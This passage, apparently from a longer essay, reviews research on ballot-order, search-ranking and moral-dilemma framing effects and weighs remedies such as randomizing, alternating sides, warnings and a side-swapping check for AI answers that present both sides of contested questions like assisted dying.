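The remaining drawback is that position no longer carries information, but people may still expect it to and rely on it. South Korean ballots list the parties by their number of seats in the national legislature. The election for head of the school system is held on the same day, but its ballot has no party labels and lists candidates in random order. Lee and Song found that when the draw put a candidate with ties to the first-listed party at the top, the share of invalid votes was 0.18 percentage points lower. They think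 some voters were looking for their party's candidate in the usual place. The effect is small compared with the total share of invalid votes in these elections, which was about 5%.

Voters can also wrongly infer a candidate's party from the ballot order, and vote counts don't show this mistake. *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes* (Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) examines elections in North Carolina where presidential candidates had party labels but candidates for judge did not. The Democrat came first in the presidential race, while the candidates for judge were listed alphabetically. A voter who assumed that the first candidate for judge was also a Democrat could have voted for the wrong person.

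In a balanced answer, the order of the arguments matters most as a signal of strength when the arguments differ in strength. Suppose each side has one strong argument and two weak ones, and a hurried reader looks only at the first argument on each side. If the AI puts the strongest first, the reader compares the two best arguments. If it shuffles each side's arguments, the reader does so only one time in nine, and four times in nine compares one side's best argument with a weak one from the other.

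### What a new order doesn't touch

Shuffling also leaves the sentences unchanged. Suppose the answer tells Ruth's story in the case for legalization but illustrates the case against only with a percentage. If her story moves readers 5 points toward legalization wherever it appears, and going first adds 2 points to either side, support that starts at 50% rises to 57% when the supporters' case comes first and 53% when it comes second. Randomizing the order for each reader gives an average of 55%, which removes the 2-point effect of order but leaves the 5-point effect of the story. It would also leave the effect of a loaded restatement of the question at the top.

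An AI could randomize these choices too, giving half its readers Ruth's story and the other half Tom's. The treatment might then be fair overall, but every reader would get a lopsided text, which the AI could easily have avoided by treating both sides alike. Randomizing is better suited to choices that have no even-handed option, such as which side comes first.

### Why randomize anyway

The strongest evidence against a fixed order is that the small advantages it gives may add up. Edwards compared members of the US Congress from states that list primary candidates alphabetically with those from states that randomize or rotate the order. In the alphabetical states, 71.2% of members had surnames up to "Mi", compared with 61.8% in the others. Edwards suggests that a slight advantage in early contests helps people reach later ones, and estimates that alphabetical ballots shift about ten seats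 in each Congress.

The estimate is probably too high, because it uses the widest gap anywhere in the alphabet, and the states may differ in other ways. But leaving out Hispanic members, who were more common in the comparison states, widened the gap. Surnames in four state legislatures also shifted in the expected direction when the state adopted or dropped alphabetical order.

An AI's habits could add up in a similar way, since one person may ask it dozens of political questions. If it always presented the case for change first, each answer might have a negligible effect, but together they might noticeably shift the reader's views. Randomizing the order separately for each answer would keep these effects from all favoring the same side. It would also keep the wording of a user's question from determining which side goes first.

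Randomizing also makes the order effect measurable, as California's lottery did for ballots. A company that tossed a coin to order the arguments in each answer could ask a sample of willing readers for their opinion. With about 5,000 readers, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point difference in the million-reader example.

### Whole sides or single arguments

Under the Tasmanian Electoral Commission's *Approved Procedure* (2005), officials draw lots for the order of the party columns and for the order of the names within each column. An AI presenting three arguments per side could likewise randomly choose which side goes first and then shuffle each side's arguments, which gives 72 possible orders. It could instead shuffle all six arguments regardless of side, and only one in ten of the resulting orders would keep each side's arguments together.

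The belief-adjustment model gives a rough estimate of how much each method leaves to chance. The table uses the earlier example of an undecided reader with full sensitivity and six arguments of strength 0.3. Each method averages 0.5 over all its orders, so none biases the total. The last column shows how far a single reader typically ends up from 0.5 (root mean square).

| Method | Possible orders | Typical distance from 0.5 |
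|---|---|---|
| Keep each side together and toss for which opens | 2 | 0.22 |
| Rotate all six arguments, starting with the sides in blocks | 6 | 0.14 |
| Shuffle all six arguments | 720 | 0.12 |
| Alternate between the sides and toss for which opens | 2 | 0.08 |

By this measure, shuffling individual arguments is better than flipping a coin to decide which side goes first, because shuffling usually mixes the two sides' arguments. Alternating between sides is better still, and it can keep each objection next to its reply. But these figures apply to readers who revise their opinion after every argument. For readers who judge only at the end, presenting each side as a block may be only slightly worse by this measure and easier to follow, particularly when one argument builds on another. The model also assumes that an argument is equally strong in every position, which would often be untrue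 after a shuffle.

Randomizing which side comes first can leave the strongest argument first in each side's case. But a program would have to swap two finished halves, because an AI that writes a new answer in the randomly chosen order may also change the arguments. The writer must also avoid phrases such as "critics reply", which make sense only in the second half.

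## Warnings, expertise, reflection and page layout as remedies

Randomizing the order doesn't make any individual reader less sensitive to it, but a warning, expertise or a request to think for longer might. A writer can instead change the text, for example by putting the two sides next to each other.

### Warning readers about order

Luchins found that participants judged a stranger mostly by the first of two conflicting descriptions, but that a warning about first impressions could reverse this effect. Lawson's 1968 review of jury research, as summarized in Temple Law's *Brain Lessons* (2022), gives a milder account, probably of the same experiments, in which the warning had "some success" in reducing primacy.

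Readers who are warned not to rely on their first impression learn which way to correct their judgment but not by how much, so the warning may either reduce the order effect or reverse it. If, for example, the side that comes first has a 4-point advantage, a warning that moves judgments 2 points toward the second side halves that advantage, but one that moves them 8 points gives the second side a 4-point advantage.

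A warning can also push readers in the wrong direction. In Haugtvedt and Wegener's experiments, people who thought little about the messages favoured the second one. A warning about first impressions may therefore push the student skimming the assisted-dying answer for a seminar further toward the second side, which she already favours because it came last.

Most research on warnings examines a single appeal that argues against the recipient's own view. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, combined studies of such appeals in two meta-analyses and noted that earlier reviews had reported a variety of effects. A balanced answer, by contrast, argues in both directions, so a reader told to be on guard could easily apply the advice only to the side they dislike.

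Specific warnings seem to work better than vague ones. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people relied less on retracted information after a detailed explanation of how such information keeps influencing people, though they still relied on it somewhat. Ludolph, Allam and Schulz (2016) put warnings next to search results about vaccination. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) reports that general warnings about misleading information had little or no effect unless clear factual information came with them.

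### Alerts on biased search results

Epstein and colleagues tested more specific warnings with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Participants used a mock search engine to decide between David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main candidates for British prime minister in 2015. Everyone could open the same 30 pages, 15 favouring each man. One group saw the pro-Cameron pages ranked first, another saw the pro-Miliband pages first, and a third saw the two alternate.

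A third of the participants saw no alert. Another third saw a banner saying which candidate the ranking favoured, or that it favoured neither. The rest saw the banner and a label beside every result showing which candidate that page supported. The table covers the two biased rankings:

| Alert | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate | Net gain as a share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
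| None | 39.0% | 19.1 points |
| Banner | 22.1% | 11.0 points |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% | 6.5 points |

The better alert removed about two-thirds of the effect. People who saw the labels clicked more on the lower results, especially around the sixteenth, where the list switched to the other candidate, so the alert seems to have worked partly by changing what they read. More people also moved away from the favoured candidate (50 out of 800, compared with 29 without an alert), so some may have reacted against the ranking.

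Alternating the results worked better than either alert. Among the 400 people who saw alternating results and no alert, 52 switched to Miliband and 39 switched to Cameron, a net change of about 3 points that chance could easily produce. These 91 switches were not many fewer than the 105 or 106 in each of the biased groups. Alternation stopped most of the changes from going the same way, but it didn't make people harder to persuade.

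These figures probably overstate what either remedy would do for a balanced answer. Epstein and colleagues chose the most one-sided pages they had, recruited people who were unlikely to hold strong opinions on the election, and describe their results as an upper bound. Search users also mostly read the top results, so alternating the two sides changes which side they read about. Alternating can do the same for someone who stops halfway through an answer on assisted dying, but a reader who finishes gets the same arguments either way.

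An AI also has little reason to attach an alert to its own answer. If it could detect that the answer favoured supporters of legalization, it could rewrite it. Knowing only that supporters came first wouldn't be enough to tell readers which way to correct, because some readers favour the first side and others the last. Alerts make more sense from a tool that can't change the text, such as the browser extension that Epstein and colleagues propose.

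### Philosophers and the order of moral dilemmas

A person who has thought about a question for years should be harder to sway by how it is presented. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this on professional philosophers, using moral dilemmas that most of them already knew.

Two of the dilemmas involve a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, a bystander can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Most people find Push worse. But those who read Push first tend to judge Switch almost as harshly, while those who read Switch first accept it and still condemn Push.

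*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups. The order of the dilemmas even seemed to influence which principles philosophers endorsed. After the dilemmas, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after reading the Switch dilemma first, and 46% after reading the Push dilemma first.

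When the researchers arranged two pairs of dilemmas to push in the same direction, the gap grew to 42 percentage points (70% against 28%). Among philosophy PhDs with a specialization or competence in ethics, it was 33 points (62% against 29%).

One objection was that the philosophers might not have known the cases well or held settled views on them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, therefore asked participants about both. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), participants rated Switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second (*d* = 0.62). When Switch came first, 24% of participants rated Push and Switch equally, compared with 45% when Push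 came first.

Philosophers did not show a detectably smaller order effect than the other participants, although the study was large enough to find even a small difference. Neither familiarity with the dilemmas nor a previously stable opinion made a detectable difference. Professors specializing in ethics showed a larger shift than other philosophers, but this difference could be due to chance.

The effect on principles did not replicate. This time 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that only 66 of their philosophers were in conditions close to those of the first study, too few for a fair comparison. For now, there is good evidence that order changes experts' judgments of particular cases but only weak evidence that it changes their principles.

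Order also affected the two cases unequally, changing judgments of Switch by a full point but judgments of Push by only 0.3. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that this is a general pattern in which order affects only judgments of actions people normally accept, and only when they have just considered one they reject. If something similar happens with arguments, going first could help one side more than the other, and randomizing the order can't fully correct that imbalance.

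These experiments used two separate dilemmas, though, rather than two sides of one debate. Participants also rated the first dilemma before they saw the second, so a wish to be consistent could explain much of the effect. Most readers of a balanced answer aren't asked for a rating halfway through. The experiments show that expertise doesn't protect people from every order effect, but we can't infer from them how large the effect would be for a doctor reading about assisted dying.

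### Asking people to reflect

In the 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to think carefully about each case, including other ways of describing it and arguments for and against their first reaction. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first dilemma compared with 49.

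The extra time changed people's judgments. Those who reflected rated the two dilemmas equally 39% of the time, compared with 54% for the rest. But it didn't detectably reduce the effect of order. People seem to have thought more about the difference between pushing someone and pulling a lever, but still let their answer to the first dilemma influence their answer to the second.

Reflection didn't reduce the effect of wording either. Participants read about a disaster expected to kill hundreds of people and chose between a program with a certain outcome and a gamble. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the researchers described the outcomes as deaths, but only 32% did when they described the same outcomes as lives saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%. David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would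 make the difference more reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, partly because experts presumably knew that the numbers were meant to be exact.

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann compared moral philosophers with laypeople on five kinds of framing. Both groups were susceptible overall and did not differ significantly. Philosophers may have done better on one scenario, in which a man can save five swimmers by diverting a shark toward a fisherman. Laypeople's agreement depended significantly on whether the question mentioned the five he would save or the one he would kill, and philosophers' did not. But Horvath and Wiegmann accept that this result would not remain significant after correcting for testing several scenarios.

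Telling readers to "take a moment to consider both sides" probably won't reduce these effects much, and the training that Tubbs and colleagues gave in 1993 didn't remove recency effects either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman think that training with feedback or changes to how choices are presented may be more promising. Feedback is hard to give on a question like assisted dying, so changing the presentation is the remaining option.

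### How many judgments change

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the options by their good outcomes to some people and by their bad outcomes to others. The average effect was *d* = 0.50, or 0.22 after a correction for unpublished null results. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, these effects would be differences of 10 points and about 4 points. The meta-analysis covers wording, so it doesn't measure the average size of order effects.

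Some philosophers have argued from such results that moral intuitions are unreliable. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that the evidence doesn't show this. Two groups can differ noticeably even if most people would give the same answer under either presentation.

The reply that most judgments don't change is more plausible for some experiments than for others. By the same reasoning as with the million readers, order determined the answers of at least 21% of people when they compared Push and Switch, so up to 79% would have answered the same in either order. But wording determined the choices of at least 47% of philosophers in the disaster scenarios. That leaves at most 53% who would have chosen the same under either wording, and they are a majority only if almost nobody reacted against the wording.

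These are minimums, because each person saw only one version first. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong addressed this in *Moral framing effects within subjects* by testing four kinds of moral framing on the same people. They concluded that their results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

### Two columns

A table or a pair of columns lets readers see both sides at once and move between them. This might help readers who would otherwise forget an argument from the first side by the time they reach its counterpart.

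There is little direct evidence on how setting arguments in columns affects readers' opinions. The closest comes from Qiao and Lagnado's study using a criminal case, where order made no detectable difference to people who read each side's evidence as a set. This suggests that showing arguments together could help, but the study didn't test columns, and participants still read all of one side before the other.

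Side-by-side columns also still have an order, since readers of English will probably start on the left. Being listed first helped both main presidential candidates on New Hampshire's ballots, even though each party had its own column. On a phone, two columns often become one, with the left column on top. Screen-reading software reads columns one after the other, and an AI that speaks its answers can't use them.

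Rows can also suggest that one argument answers another when both can be true, as when the argument from suffering sits opposite the worry about pressure on patients. A writer who wants to fill every row may invent a weak argument to sit opposite a strong one. The weak argument could then harm the side it was supposed to help, as in the experiment with the sticks.

### Alternating point and reply

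The search experiment gives the best evidence for alternating, though it alternated whole web pages. A mock theft case used a single body of material but gives weaker evidence. As Temple Law describes it, Engel, Timme and Glöckner (2020) gave people 12 pieces of information about an employee accused of robbing the company safe. When the incriminating evidence came first and the exculpatory evidence last, 32% voted to convict, compared with 40% when the two kinds were balanced throughout. No group read the incriminating evidence last, so we don't know whether 40% lies midway between the conviction rates for the two one-sided orders.

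Alternation has a weakness if each pair runs the same way. An answer that always gives a supporter's argument and then an opponent's reply lets opponents have the last word three times. The writer can avoid this by reversing the middle pair. With F for an argument in favour of legalization and A for one against, the order becomes

F A, A F, F A.

The belief-adjustment model gives a rough idea of the benefit. For an undecided reader with full sensitivity and arguments of strength 0.3, the gap between the two possible versions of each layout is:

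| Layout | Final belief in the two versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| One side, then the other | 0.28 and 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Simple alternation | 0.42 and 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Alternation with the middle pair reversed | 0.47 and 0.53 | 0.07 |

Reversing the middle pair cuts the remaining order effect by more than half. Its one small drawback is that two arguments from the same side sometimes appear together. Like the earlier estimates from this model, these figures apply only to people who revise their opinion after every argument.

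Some arguments have no natural reply. A second opinion might answer the concern that doctors sometimes get a prognosis wrong, but nothing comparable answers the view that helping someone die conflicts with the purpose of medicine. Forcing that view into a pair with a reply could turn a basic moral disagreement into a technical problem.

### Length, detail and wording

Equal word counts are easy to check but do little to guarantee balance, since sixty words can hold three separate arguments or a single story. A writer should first count each side's pieces of evidence, which influence readers more dependably than length does. When the evidence is unequal, the writer should not pad one side to make the lengths match.

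Matching the detail means giving both sides a story or both a percentage. As with Ruth and Tom, this removes the vivid side's advantage on average, but individual answers can still be uneven.

Wording is the easiest of these to improve. "Assisted suicide" and "medical aid in dying" each suggest a judgment, and a writer can look for a term that people on both sides use about themselves and their opponents. If there isn't one, the writer can give both terms and say who uses each. Statistics can also be stated both ways, for example that doctors' forecasts were right for 80 patients in 100 and wrong for 20.

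Some indirect evidence supports giving readers both wordings of a statistic. Participants in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study chose a program for one disaster, then read about another disaster in the opposite wording. Their second choices depended less on the wording than their first choices did. However, the first wording seems to have acted as an anchor, so whichever half of a statistic comes first could still have more influence.

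### Checking an answer by swapping the sides

A writer can look for uneven treatment by producing a mirror image of the answer. For an AI, the check could run like this:

1. Exchange the two halves and repair any phrases that depend on the order. If the answer reads badly with opponents first, the original probably made their case as a set of replies to supporters.
2. In a new conversation, ask whether assisted dying should stay illegal, and compare which side opens and which arguments appear.
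3. For each side, count the arguments, the pieces of evidence, the named people and the words that express doubt.
4. Give each version to some supporters and some opponents of legalization, and ask them how fairly it treats their side.

Swapping the reporting verbs often reveals a slant. For example, a writer might say that supporters "point out" that some suffering can't be treated, while critics "claim" that patients may feel pressure. "Point out" implies that the statement is true, while "claim" leaves it in doubt. If the writer would object to the swapped version, the original has the same fault in the other direction.

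If supporters rate an answer's fairness at 5.5 out of 7 and opponents rate it at 3.5, the answer may favour supporters, or opponents may be harder to please. Fairness ratings are more useful for comparing drafts. A revision that raises opponents' rating by a point and lowers supporters' by 0.2 has probably removed something that opponents reasonably disliked.

Readers can also miss a bias that affects them. In the search experiment, only 8.1% of those who saw no alert showed signs of noticing the bias, although the biased rankings had increased the favoured candidate's votes by 39%. Epstein and colleagues counted only people who described the bias in certain words, so the true figure may be higher. People make the opposite mistake too. In the experiments by Collins and colleagues, they rated vivid messages as more persuasive when they were not. A good fairness rating therefore isn't evidence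 that readers would have the same opinions if the answer's two sides were in the other order. To find that out, the tester also has to ask readers for their opinions.

AI can't entirely replace human readers as judges of balance. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's retelling experiment, an AI judge found little advocacy in texts that people rated as clearly less balanced than the original. When a model checks its own answer, the tendencies that shaped the answer may also affect the check.

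The check can't find an argument missing from both versions, such as one that neither the AI nor the raters know. It also favours treating both sides equally, which is a mistake when the evidence is stronger on one side. For example, an answer about whether homeopathy works better than a placebo could pass every step and still mislead readers by giving isolated favourable studies as much respect as the overall evidence against it.

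The table shows how each remedy influences order, framing and salience effects. "No direct effect" means that the remedy does not change that feature of the text.

| Remedy | Order | Wording | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about first impressions | Can reduce primacy or turn it into recency | Not designed for it | Not designed for it |
| Alert naming the favoured side | Removed up to two-thirds of the effect in search results | Little evidence | Little evidence |
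| Expertise | No detectable protection in moral dilemmas | Little or no protection | Little evidence |
| Time to reflect | No detectable reduction | No detectable reduction | Little evidence |
| Random order | Balances the effect across readers, but not for each reader | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Two columns | May help comparison, but one column is still first | No direct effect | No direct effect |
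| Alternating the sides | Almost no net shift in search results; should reduce recency in a single text | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Equal length and evidence | No direct effect | Prevents one side from seeming better supported | No direct effect |
| Matched detail | No direct effect | Helps if both sides get the same kind of statistic | Removes the average advantage, but one text may still lean |
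| Shared terms, or both wordings | No direct effect | Should weaken the effect, though the first wording may still anchor | No direct effect |
| Swapping the sides as a check | Shows whether one side always opens | Finds unequal verbs, terms and expressions of doubt | Finds unequal examples, but can't predict their effect |
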